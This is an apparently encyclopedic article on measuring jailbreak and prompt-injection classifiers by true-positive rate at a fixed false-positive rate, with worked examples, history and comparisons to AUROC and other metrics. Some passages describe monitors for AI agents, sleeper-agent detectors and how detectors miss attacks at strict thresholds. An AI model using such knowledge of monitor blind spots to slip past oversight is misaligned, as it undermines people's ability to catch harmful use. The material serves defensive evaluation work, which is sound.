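# True-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate as a measure of jailbreak classifiers

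## What the metric measures and how it is computed

The true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) measures the share of attacks a detector catches when it is allowed to flag only a small, stated share of harmless inputs. Researchers use it to compare jailbreak classifiers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give harmful help it should refuse, and a jailbreak classifier is an automated system that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange for harmfulness and flags it if the score is high enough. A result such as "46% TPR at 1% FPR" means that the classifier flagged 46% of the attacks in a test at the threshold where it flagged 1% of a stated set of harmless requests.

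### Where the classifier sits and what a flag does

Some classifiers read only the user's prompt, so they can stop a request before the model writes anything. Others read the model's response. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that detectors that judge by the response alone also flag toxic answers that no jailbreak produced. Hybrid systems, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, check both the prompt and the response. Other detectors examine the model's hidden representations or gradients while it processes the prompt. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these "model-internal" detectors and a simpler one that measures how improbable the prompt's text is.

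The effect of a false alarm depends on what the system does with flagged items. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the related problem of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in the data a model works on. That system blocks flagged queries and returns a refusal, so a false alarm turns away somebody with an ordinary question. Other systems pass flagged items to human analysts, who then spend time reviewing false alarms.

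### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag any item that scores above a threshold. Each test item then falls into one of four categories. A flagged harmful item is a true positive, and an unflagged one is a false negative, or miss. A flagged benign item is a false positive, and an unflagged one is a true negative.

The two rates come straight from the boxes:

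TPR = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

The TPR, also called recall or the detection rate, has only harmful items in its denominator, and the FPR has only benign ones. Doubling the number of benign prompts by drawing more from the same source therefore changes neither rate, except by chance.

Both rates depend on what the tester counts as harmful and benign, and these definitions vary between papers. Tehabsim and colleagues count an attack prompt as harmful whether or not it would have worked, so they interpret their TPR as the share of attack prompts detected rather than harmful answers prevented. The difference may be large, because when they checked by hand 40 model answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter test of actionable harm. Piet and colleagues let their main detector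 label a failed jailbreak attempt either benign or malicious. Jacob and colleagues count a prompt as benign if it contains no injection, even if it is toxic or breaks the provider's rules in some other way.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more jailbreaks through, and lowering it does the opposite. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, from the corner where the classifier flags nothing (both rates are 0%) to the corner where it flags everything (both are 100%). TPR at 1% FPR is the height of this curve where FPR is 1%, very close to its left edge.

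People often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, the AUROC. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a paper in *Radiology*, interpreted this area as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a jailbreak classifier, it is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Scoring at random gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

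### From a budget to a threshold

To get from a false-positive budget (the highest FPR that the evaluator or operator has decided to accept) to a TPR takes four steps.

1. Choose the budget, α, and collect a set of benign items, the calibration set C.
2. Run the classifier on every item in C and put the scores in order.
3. Take as the threshold τ the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. For α = 1% this is the score that 99% of the benign items do not exceed.
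4. Run the classifier on the attacks and count the share that score above τ.

In symbols close to those of Tehabsim and colleagues, with s(x) for the score of item x and A for the set of attacks:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C }

TPR = (number of x in A with s(x) > τ) / (number of x in A)

The attacks play no part in choosing τ. Benign traffic alone settles where the line goes.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 benign prompts, 100 harmful ones, and a classifier that scores each from 0 to 1. An FPR of 5% allows 50 false alarms. The classifier flags only prompts that score strictly above the threshold, so the tester sets the threshold at the 51st-highest benign score, say 0.62. If 81 of the harmful prompts score above 0.62, the TPR at 5% FPR is 81%.

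A 1% false-positive rate allows only 10 false alarms, so the threshold rises to the 11th-highest benign score, 0.88. The classifier now misses 35 of the attacks it caught before, those with scores above 0.62 but no higher than 0.88, and still catches 46.

| Budget | Threshold | Harmful: flagged | Harmful: missed | Benign: flagged | Benign: passed | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.62 | 81 | 19 | 50 | 950 | 81% |
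| 1% | 0.88 | 46 | 54 | 10 | 990 | 46% |

Both rows use the same classifier and the same scores. Under the stricter false-positive limit, the classifier flagged 40 fewer benign prompts per thousand but missed 35 more attacks per hundred.

These two results only loosely constrain the AUROC, which is the fraction of the 100,000 possible pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with ties counting as half. The 46 top-scoring attacks each outscore at least 990 benign prompts, and the next 35 each outscore at least 950. The AUROC is therefore at least about 0.79, even if the other 19 attacks score below every benign prompt. If every attack instead scored as high as the table allows, the AUROC would be about 0.99. Two classifiers could therefore share both of these TPRs but have very different AUROCs, or share an AUROC but have very different TPRs.

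### Details that alter the number

In the toy example, the FPR is exactly 5% because the tester set the threshold on the same prompts that are counted in the table. On other benign prompts, the share flagged, called the realised FPR, will be somewhat different. Tehabsim and colleagues keep the calibration and test prompts separate and report the realised FPR next to the budget. In one test, they used ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, to set thresholds at a 5% budget for MTK, a detector that uses a language model's hidden representations. On 500 other ToxicChat prompts, MTK's realised FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4%, depending on which of four language models it used. That is about as close to the budget as the procedure can get with around a thousand calibration prompts, when they come from the same source as the test prompts.

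Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the evaluation data, and wrote that they should have used a separate validation set. An operator has no labelled test data to tune on, so the resulting TPR is measured at thresholds the operator could not have found in advance.

Coarse scores cause a different problem. If many benign items share the same score, a threshold flags either all of them or none, so the FPR moves in steps. One of the detectors that Piet and colleagues built uses as its score the number of distinct kinds of harm in a model's answers to ten test requests. Such a detector has only a handful of usable thresholds, and there may be none that flags 1% of benign prompts, or 0.1%. Some detectors in the comparison by Jacob and colleagues had no threshold below the maximum score that met the strictest budgets, and the table lists their TPR at those budgets as 0%. These zeros occur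 because the scores are too coarse near the top of the range, and the same detector might catch a fair number of attacks at a slightly looser budget.

Tehabsim and colleagues compute a separate TPR for each attack family, meaning a group of jailbreak prompts made by the same kind of method, and then take the plain mean over twelve families. A family with 19 prompts therefore counts as much as a family with 500. If they had pooled all the prompts, the large families would have dominated the result. Either choice is defensible, but the two can give different figures for the same classifier on the same data.

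### Where the idea came from

Fixing one error rate and minimizing the other is an old idea in statistics. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would not go wrong too often in the long run, rather than a way to establish whether any single hypothesis is true. Such a rule might, for example, reject a true hypothesis at most once in a hundred times. Among all the rules within this limit, they wanted the one that accepts a false hypothesis least often. If the hypothesis is "this prompt is benign", the rate of wrongful rejection is the FPR, and the TPR is one minus the rate of wrongful acceptance.

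They also showed that when the hypothesis and the alternative are both fully specified, the best rule is to reject the hypothesis whenever the data are sufficiently more probable under the alternative than under the hypothesis. A classifier that ranked prompts by the ratio of these two probabilities would have the highest attainable TPR at every false-positive rate. Nobody can write down this ratio for chatbot prompts, so in practice classifiers use a trained model's score instead.

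One of Neyman and Pearson's worked examples is, in today's terms, a comparison of two detectors at 1% FPR. The task was to detect, from five measurements, that a population with a known mean had a larger standard deviation than assumed. They fixed the rate of false rejection at 1% for two statistics and compared how often each missed the difference. When the true standard deviation was twice the assumed one, the better statistic missed the difference 42% of the time and the other 49%. When it was three times the assumed one, they missed it 11% and 17% of the time. Neyman and Pearson did not consider how strict to be about false rejections a mathematical question. They compared it to a court's choice between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and left it to the investigator.

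ROC curves came from signal detection theory, which models how well a receiver picks a signal out of noise. Medical researchers adopted them to judge diagnostic tests and gave the metric something like its present name. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed "the TP ratio at a fixed FP ratio", which they shortened to TPFP, and showed how to put confidence limits around it. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed measuring the area under only the part of the curve that covers the false-positive rates a researcher cares about. McClish compared the curves for head scans read with and without the patient's clinical history, both over a range of false-positive rates fixed beforehand and at a single point. McClish's *Determining a Range of False-positive Rates for Which ROC Curves Differ* (1990) set out a method for finding the false-positive rates at which two tests really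 differ in the share of cases they catch.

Computer security had long designed for low false-positive rates, for instance in detecting malware and network intrusions. Machine-learning privacy research adopted the practice later, for membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Rezaei and Liu (2020) argued in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that published attacks looked good only because the reports left out their high false-alarm rates. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) set a standard by urging researchers to report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and to draw the full ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which make the low-FPR end visible. To show what older measures had hidden, they described a simple attack that guessed membership correctly 60%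 of the time on a balanced test but had a TPR of 0% at 0.1% FPR. A true positive is a success for the attacker in membership inference and for the defender in jailbreak classification, but the calculation is identical.

A later forum post, *PSA*, gave the same advice to AI alignment researchers. It responded to an Anthropic article about classifiers for "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a hidden cue triggers bad behavior. Those classifiers had AUROCs of about 97% to 99%, which were too close together to compare easily. *PSA* asked for TPRs at 0.1%, 1% and 5% FPR and for logarithmic plots, and a reply provided both.

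Researchers studying attacks against language models were using the metric by early 2025. In *PromptShield*, Jacob and colleagues reported TPRs for prompt-injection detectors at four FPRs from 1% down to 0.05%. They believed they were the first to set thresholds for such detectors by choosing a target FPR. Piet and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *PromptShield*, reported TPRs for jailbreak detectors at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%.

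## Why evaluators fix the false-positive rate

Evaluators fix the false-positive rate for two reasons. Attacks are so rare in ordinary traffic that a moderate rate produces far more false alarms than detected attacks. Two classifiers also can't be compared fairly if one flags more harmless prompts than the other.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. It depends on the two rates and on the base rate π, the share of all traffic that is harmful:

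precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Precision is the share of traffic that the classifier flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags in total.

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, so 100 are harmful and 9,999,900 are benign. The table shows the results at four false-positive rates in the best case, where the classifier catches every attack.

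| FPR | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 100 | 50% |

An operator with traffic like this needs a very low FPR. Even an FPR of 0.1% leaves about 100 false flags for every true one, and precision reaches one half only when the FPR is as low as the base rate. The toy classifier with a 46% TPR at 1% FPR would do worse, with 46 true flags among roughly 100,000. At the same threshold, 46 of its 56 flags were right on its test set of 100 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, a precision of 82%. Its precision is lower on the operator's traffic only because harmful prompts are much rarer there.

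A flag that is probably false can still be informative. In terms of odds,

odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before × (TPR / FPR)

so a classifier that catches everything at 0.1% FPR raises the odds a thousandfold, from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. That is too weak to justify accusing a user, but it is a good reason to look again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study from 2025, tested systems of this kind, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious prompts to an expensive one. They worked out the running cost from harmless prompts alone, because they assumed that harmful ones make up a negligible fraction of real traffic.

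Low precision matters most when people have to review the flagged requests. If the system refuses those requests automatically, the FPR is the share of ordinary requests it refuses, whatever the base rate. At an FPR of 1%, it refuses one ordinary request in a hundred.

Wrongful refusals add up over a conversation. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a study of monitors for AI agents, Gao (2026) calculates that if a safe task offers n independent chances for a false alarm, each with probability p, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and ten chances, that is 40%. With p at 1%, a user who sends twenty harmless requests has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Real false alarms are not independent, since a person who asks many questions about toxicology may trigger several or none. Without independence, the chance could lie anywhere from p to n times p. A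 false-positive budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states whether it applies to a prompt, an exchange or a whole conversation.

### The argument in intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem well before chatbots existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a positive test result without considering how rare the condition is.

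The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same FPR, 58% would be correct. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct even if it caught every intrusion.

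Lowering the FPR can improve precision much more than raising the TPR can. Halving the FPR has the same effect on precision as doubling the TPR, but a TPR of 70% can increase only by a factor of about 1.4 before it reaches 100%, while an FPR can fall by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

Axelsson assumed that a single security officer, who also had other duties, would respond to the alarms. No experiments had measured how many false alarms such a person would tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most of them would have lost faith in a device that was wrong half the time. Axelsson advised measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than against the number of false alarms that could occur. By that standard, several detectors in the published evaluations had false-positive rates ten to a thousand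 times too high, and some of these still caught fewer than 70% of intrusions.

Evaluators learn almost nothing about a classifier from the share of unflagged exchanges that are benign. Almost all exchanges are benign, so almost all unflagged ones are too, however bad the classifier is. In the chatbot example, 99.999% of unflagged exchanges would be harmless even if the classifier never flagged anything.

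Axelsson's base rate was an informed guess, as is the 1 in 100,000 used above. An operator can observe its flag rate directly but has to estimate how much of its traffic is harmful. Small false-positive budgets make sense even if that estimate is well off. If attacks were ten times as common, a classifier that caught every attack at 1% FPR would still have 99% false positives among its flags.

### What the Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies

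Once somebody has chosen a budget, finding the best classifier is a well-defined mathematical problem. Let φ(x) be the probability that a rule flags item x, which for most rules is either 0 or 1. Let Y be 1 for harmful items and 0 for benign ones. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, states the problem as:

maximize E[φ(X) | Y = 1] subject to E[φ(X) | Y = 0] ≤ α

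The first expectation is the TPR and the second is the FPR. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the solution. Write f₁(x) for the probability density of x among harmful items and f₀(x) for its density among benign ones. The best rule flags x whenever

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > k

with k chosen so that the FPR is exactly α. If many items have a ratio of exactly k, the rule flags some of them at random to use up the budget.

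The proof is short. Call the lemma's rule φ* and let φ be any other rule within the budget. For every x,

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) × (f₁(x) − k f₀(x)) ≥ 0

because φ* flags everything for which the second bracket is positive and nothing for which it is negative. Adding this up over all x gives

TPR* − TPR ≥ k × (FPR* − FPR)

The false-positive rate of φ* equals the fixed limit and that of φ is no higher, so the right-hand side is at least zero, and φ* catches at least as many attacks as φ. Flagging an input adds f₀ in false alarms and f₁ in detections, so the best rule flags the inputs with the highest ratio f₁/f₀ first and stops when the false-positive rate reaches the limit.

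The budget α changes the cut-off k but not the ranking, so a classifier that used the true ratio would have the highest AUROC and the highest TPR at every budget. An evaluator could identify such a classifier with either measure. Real classifiers only approximate the ratio, some better at the top of the ranking and others lower down, so their ROC curves can cross, and which classifier has the highest TPR can depend on the budget.

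The lemma gives the best test for a stated maximum false-positive rate, but it gives no reason to choose 1% over 0.1% or 5%. Neyman and Pearson left that choice to the investigator. Gao notes that an operator could instead assign a value b to detections and a cost c to false alarms, then maximize b × TPR − c × FPR minus the cost of running the monitor. This calculation is more complete, but it requires values for b and c, which Gao's own experiments did not measure and which are harder to agree on than a cap on false alarms.

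The lemma also assumes that both distributions are known. An operator can sample benign traffic, but the distribution of attacks depends on people who are trying not to be flagged, and it may change as soon as they learn what gets through. Even for benign traffic, a sample does not guarantee control of the FPR. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, warn that holding the FPR to α on a sample often yields a classifier whose true FPR is much larger.

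### Comparing classifiers on equal terms

The second reason for fixing the FPR is to compare classifiers fairly. Any classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more, so a higher TPR shows that one classifier is better than another only if their FPRs match. This would be true even if attacks were common.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests whether monitors that read a model's internal activations detect harmful prompts better than the model's own refusals do. Refusal has no adjustable threshold. A model refuses some share of harmful prompts and some share of benign ones, so its refusals give a single point on the ROC plot. To compare the two fairly, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of benign prompts as the model had refused. Across 15 models, monitors that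 read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for refusal.

Matching the false-positive rates (FPRs) did not settle the question, because part of the gain came from refusals whose wording the automatic check did not recognize, and the monitors' scores largely tracked whether each model refused. Matching the FPR removes one source of unfairness but does not correct errors in the labels.

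### The rival summaries

Evaluators have at least seven other ways to summarize a classifier's performance in one number. These methods differ mainly in which false-positive rates they include and whether the result changes with the proportion of harmful items in the test set.

| Summary | False-positive rates that count | Changes with the mix of the test set? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The one at the chosen threshold | Yes |
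| F1 | The one at the chosen threshold | Yes |
| AUROC | All, equally | No |
| Precision–recall area | All, with most weight on the lowest | Yes |
| Partial AUROC | All up to a limit, equally | No, if the limit is fixed |
| FPR at a fixed TPR | Whichever one that TPR requires | No |
| Log-space AUROC | A low range, with equal weight for each tenfold step | No |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | The budget alone | No |

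**Accuracy** is the share of all items the classifier gets right. In the chatbot example, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate, while one that catches all 100 attacks at 0.1% FPR is only 99.9% accurate. As *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) points out, the overall error rate is a weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. The weights are the shares of benign and harmful items, so missing attacks barely lowers accuracy when attacks are rare.

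Testing on equal numbers of harmful and benign items avoids that problem, but accuracy then becomes the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate, so a one-point rise in FPR cancels a one-point rise in TPR. The toy classifier scores 88% at its 5% threshold and 72.5% at its 1% threshold, even though the 5% threshold produces five times as many false alarms. Carlini and colleagues object to weighting the two errors equally in privacy research, where an attacker may care about only one of them. They also object to averaging, since an attack that exposes a few people with certainty is worse for privacy than one that does slightly better than chance on everyone. This second objection applies less directly to jailbreaks, where low false-positive rates matter mostly because of the volume of benign traffic.

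**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It leaves out true negatives, the benign items that a classifier correctly passes. Like precision, it depends on the mix of jailbreaks and benign items. On the toy test set, F1 is 0.70 at the 5% threshold and 0.59 at the 1% threshold. In the chatbot's traffic the order reverses, and the values are about 0.0003 and 0.0009. Someone who chose between these two thresholds by F1 on the test set would therefore pick the one with the lower F1 in deployment.

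Akinrele and Gowda (2026) note in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that much research on detecting prompt attacks reports AUROC or macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign items. They distinguish whether a detector ranks attacks above benign prompts from whether its decisions to allow or block are acceptable under a limit on false positives, two questions that these metrics tend not to separate.

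**AUROC** answers only the ranking question, but there is a good case for it. It needs no threshold, so nobody has to defend a choice of budget. It also uses all the data. In the toy example, it draws on all 100,000 pairs of prompts, whereas the threshold for a 1% budget depends on the score of a single benign prompt, the 11th-highest. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that someone comparing methods without a particular use in mind has no grounds for preferring one ranking correction to another, and should use a measure that treats them alike. AUROC does, because swapping a benign item with a harmful one directly below it raises AUROC by the same amount wherever in the ranking they sit.

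Their own formula also shows the weakness of AUROC for this purpose:

AUROC = 1 − the average of FPR(t), with t set to the score of each harmful item in turn

AUROC counts each attack according to the FPR an operator would have to accept to catch it. If an improved classifier lowers that FPR from 60% to 50% for one attack, the attack will still be missed, because no operator would accept either rate. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% for another attack could allow an operator to catch it, yet the first change raises AUROC eleven times as much as the second.

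The part of the ROC plot below 1% FPR can contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a classifier that caught no jailbreaks at false-positive rates up to 1% could still have an AUROC of 0.99. The half of the plot above 50% FPR always supplies at least half of the area under the curve, because the curve never falls, yet Carlini and colleagues regard performance there as irrelevant in practice. AUROC weights all false-positive rates equally, which would make sense if the evaluator had no idea what the false-positive budget would be. But evaluators of jailbreak classifiers rarely know so little, because even when the exact budget is unknown, it will not be 50%.

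McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUROC where misses are very harmful, as in early cancer screening, because a doctor would then use a low threshold. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon is harmful too, but a low threshold is practical only if the system can handle the false alarms, and with 10 million exchanges a day it usually can't.

Gao found large gaps between how well monitors ranked cases and how many they detected at a fixed false-positive rate. One monitor, which predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in its data, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. However, the AUROC applied to single attempts and the detection figure to groups of ten attempts at the same task. Gao had also required at least 40 positive cases in advance and labeled the evidence insufficient.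 Two other monitors in the study give firmer evidence. The one that judged whether a prompt was high-stakes had an AUROC of 0.957 and a detection rate of 64% at the same false-positive rate. The one that judged whether a model would refuse had an AUROC of 0.935 and a detection rate of 72%. The two monitors did different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly, but a reader would not have guessed either detection rate from the AUROCs alone.

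The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) puts more weight on the top of the ranking than AUROC does. McDermott and colleagues show that the two have nearly the same formula, except that AUPRC divides each FPR by the share of all items scoring above the threshold. That share is small at the top, so mistakes there lower the score more. This suits an operator who can act on only a few flags. However, AUPRC also depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set, which evaluators choose for convenience, so AUPRCs from benchmarks with different proportions are not comparable. Carlini and colleagues prefer the ROC curve for this reason.

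McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They found 424 papers that instead claim AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare, 167 of them without a citation. They also show that selecting models by AUPRC can favor groups in which positives are common. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, selecting by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the first group, and under one procedure made it worse in the second. Choosing a jailbreak classifier by AUPRC might similarly favor English if attacks were more common in English than in other languages.

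**Partial AUROC** counts only the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR limit. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) uses it because even an FPR of 10% may be too high in practice, and sets the limit according to how imbalanced each dataset is. The measure is steadier than a single TPR because it averages over many thresholds. But evaluators must still choose the limit, and the higher FPRs within it dominate the result. With a limit of 10%, FPRs below 1% make up only a tenth of the range.

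**FPR at a fixed TPR** uses the same ROC curve but fixes the other rate. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the classifier catches, say, 95% of attacks, and reports the share of benign items it flags. This makes sense for the first stage of a two-stage system, where a false alarm only triggers a second check but a missed attack is never caught. Its weakness is that the threshold depends on the attacks. A few unusually hard ones can lower the threshold and sharply raise the FPR, and a new batch of attacks would require a new threshold even if the benign traffic had not changed.

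**Log-space AUROC** is the measure that Cunningham and colleagues chose for their work on cheap classifiers. They considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates and the TPR at a single FPR "too noisy". They therefore took the area under the ROC curve with the FPR on a logarithmic axis, from 0.1% to 10%. Scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1, this is

(1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ TPR(u) du/u, for u from a = 0.001 to b = 0.1

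Dividing by u gives every tenfold step in the false-positive rate the same weight. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts for half of the total, whereas on a linear axis with the same limits it would count for about an eleventh. Random scoring gives about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary AUROC, so the two are not on the same scale.

By this measure, a classifier made by retraining only the last layer of the guarded model did slightly better than a separate classifier that needed about a quarter of that model's computing power. The measure suits this kind of comparison because the aim is to rank designs, and chance differences between training runs could easily distort the ranking. It is less informative for an operator with a fixed limit on false positives, because half the weight goes to false-positive rates between 1% and 10%, and two classifiers with the same area may have different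 true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The benign test prompts included many that only look harmful, and Cunningham and colleagues expected far more false positives on them than in typical use. A false-positive rate of 1% on that set therefore probably corresponds to a lower one in ordinary traffic.

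## How the chosen budget changes which classifier looks best

When two ROC curves cross, one classifier catches more attacks at loose budgets and the other catches more at strict ones. An invented pair of classifiers with simple score distributions shows how this happens, and several published comparisons contain real cases.

### Two classifiers whose curves cross

Suppose classifiers A and B both give benign prompts normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A's scores for attacks have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while B's have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 2.

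To flag a share u of benign prompts, the evaluator sets the threshold z at Φ⁻¹(1 − u), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The share of attacks above the threshold is then

TPR of A = Φ(2 − z)

TPR of B = Φ((2.4 − z) / 2)

| FPR | Threshold z | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 71% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 65% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 51% |
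| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 37% |

A has the higher AUROC, 0.921 against B's 0.858, but B catches about 14 more of every hundred attacks at 1% FPR. B catches 37% of attacks at 0.1% FPR. A would have to flag almost 1% of benign prompts, nearly ten times as many, to match that.

Both results follow from the wide spread of B's attack scores. B scores 11.5% of attacks below the average benign prompt, compared with 2.3% for A, which lowers B's AUROC. But B also scores many attacks far above nearly all benign prompts, so it catches them even at a strict threshold. A's attack scores cluster around 2, so a threshold of 3.09 misses most of them.

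The curves cross where the two TPRs are equal:

2 − z = (2.4 − z) / 2

4 − 2z = 2.4 − z

z = 1.6

At a threshold of 1.6, both classifiers have an FPR of about 5.5% and catch 66% of attacks. B catches more attacks at every FPR below 5.5%, and A catches more at every FPR above it. The range below 5.5% is a small part of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so B's lead there adds only about 0.004 to its AUROC relative to A's, while A's lead over the rest adds about 0.067 to A's relative to B's.

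If B's attack scores had the same standard deviation as A's, the classifier with the higher mean would have the higher true-positive rate at every budget, and ranking the two by AUROC would always be correct. With different standard deviations, ROC curves from normally distributed scores like these cross exactly once. Real scores are less regular, so their curves may cross several times or not at all, and we can't tell which from the two AUROCs.

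### The costs that a budget implies

A budget also contains a hidden judgment about how bad a missed attack is compared with a false flag. Let M be the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false flag and π the base rate. The average cost per exchange is

π × M × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × F × FPR

Loosening the threshold slightly raises both rates. It is worth doing as long as the extra detections save more than the extra false flags cost, so the best threshold is where the two balance:

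slope of the ROC curve = ((1 − π) / π) × (F / M)

An evaluator can also read this equation backwards, starting from a threshold and working out the costs that would make it the best choice:

M / F = ((1 − π) / π) / slope

The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold equals the density of attacks at that score divided by the density of benign prompts, the same ratio that appears in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For classifier A, the slope is exp(2z − 2), which is about 14.2 at the 1% threshold. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, that threshold is best only for an operator who considers a missed attack about 7,000 times as bad as a false flag (M / F = 99,999 / 14.2).

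For the chatbot with 10 million exchanges and 100 attacks a day, flagging another 0.1% of benign traffic near A's 1% threshold would add 10,000 false flags a day and catch about 1.4 more attacks, or about 7,000 false flags for each additional attack caught. The average over all flags is lower, at about 2,700 per attack caught, because it includes the easy attacks. An operator deciding whether to move the threshold needs the figure for additional attacks.

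How bad a miss is implied to be, relative to a false flag, depends heavily on the budget and the base rate. For A, a 10% budget implies that a miss is as bad as about 57,000 false flags, and a 0.1% budget implies about 1,500. If 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the 1% budget would imply only about 70. A figure of 7,000 could be far too low if a miss means real help with a biological weapon and a false flag means a second automated check, or far too high if a miss means a rude joke and a false flag means a suspended account.

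The same budget also implies that a miss matters more with some classifiers than with others. At 1% FPR, B's curve has a slope of only about 7.5, which implies that a miss counts as much as about 13,400 false flags. An operator who put that number at 7,000 would run A at 1% but B at about 0.5%, where B catches 46% of attacks. Misses and false flags together would then be equivalent to about 540,000 false flags a day with A and 425,000 with B, so B would still be the better choice. A becomes the better choice only if a miss counts as much as more than about 41,000 false flags. At that point A would flag about 7.5% of benign traffic and B about 3.6%.

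### What default thresholds conceal

Many classifiers output a probability of harm and by default flag anything above 0.5. Jacob and colleagues object that this threshold treats false alarms and missed attacks as equally important, even though attacks are very rare in practice.

The default threshold can be even less suitable than that suggests, because a classifier's probabilities reflect the mix of attacks and benign prompts in its training data. Suppose A's developers trained it on equal numbers of each, and its probabilities were accurate for that mix. A probability of 0.5 would then correspond to z = 1, where the two densities are equal and the slope is 1. At that threshold, A catches 84% of attacks but flags 16% of benign prompts. In traffic with 1 attack per 100,000 exchanges, this would be the best threshold only if missing an attack were about 100,000 times as bad as flagging a benign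 prompt.

A classifier's default threshold can be far from a useful one. On the prompt-injection benchmark that Jacob and colleagues built, PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold and wrongly flagged 2.9% of benign inputs. On the chatbot's traffic, that FPR would mean about 290,000 false flags a day. Raising the threshold to 0.999 still left an FPR of 1.8%. Jacob and colleagues had to raise it to 0.99988 to get an FPR of about 1%, and the TPR was then 12.8%. Meta had reported a TPR of 71% at 1% FPR on its own tests.

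Jacob and colleagues compared detectors at equal false-positive rates by setting a new threshold for each detector at each of four budgets. Two pairs from their results show how much the ranking can depend on the budget. PromptGuard and InjecGuard are existing detectors. The two FLAN-T5 models are versions of the researchers' own detector, trained on the same data but with 223 million and 751 million parameters.

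| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | at 0.5% | at 0.1% | at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 35.7% |

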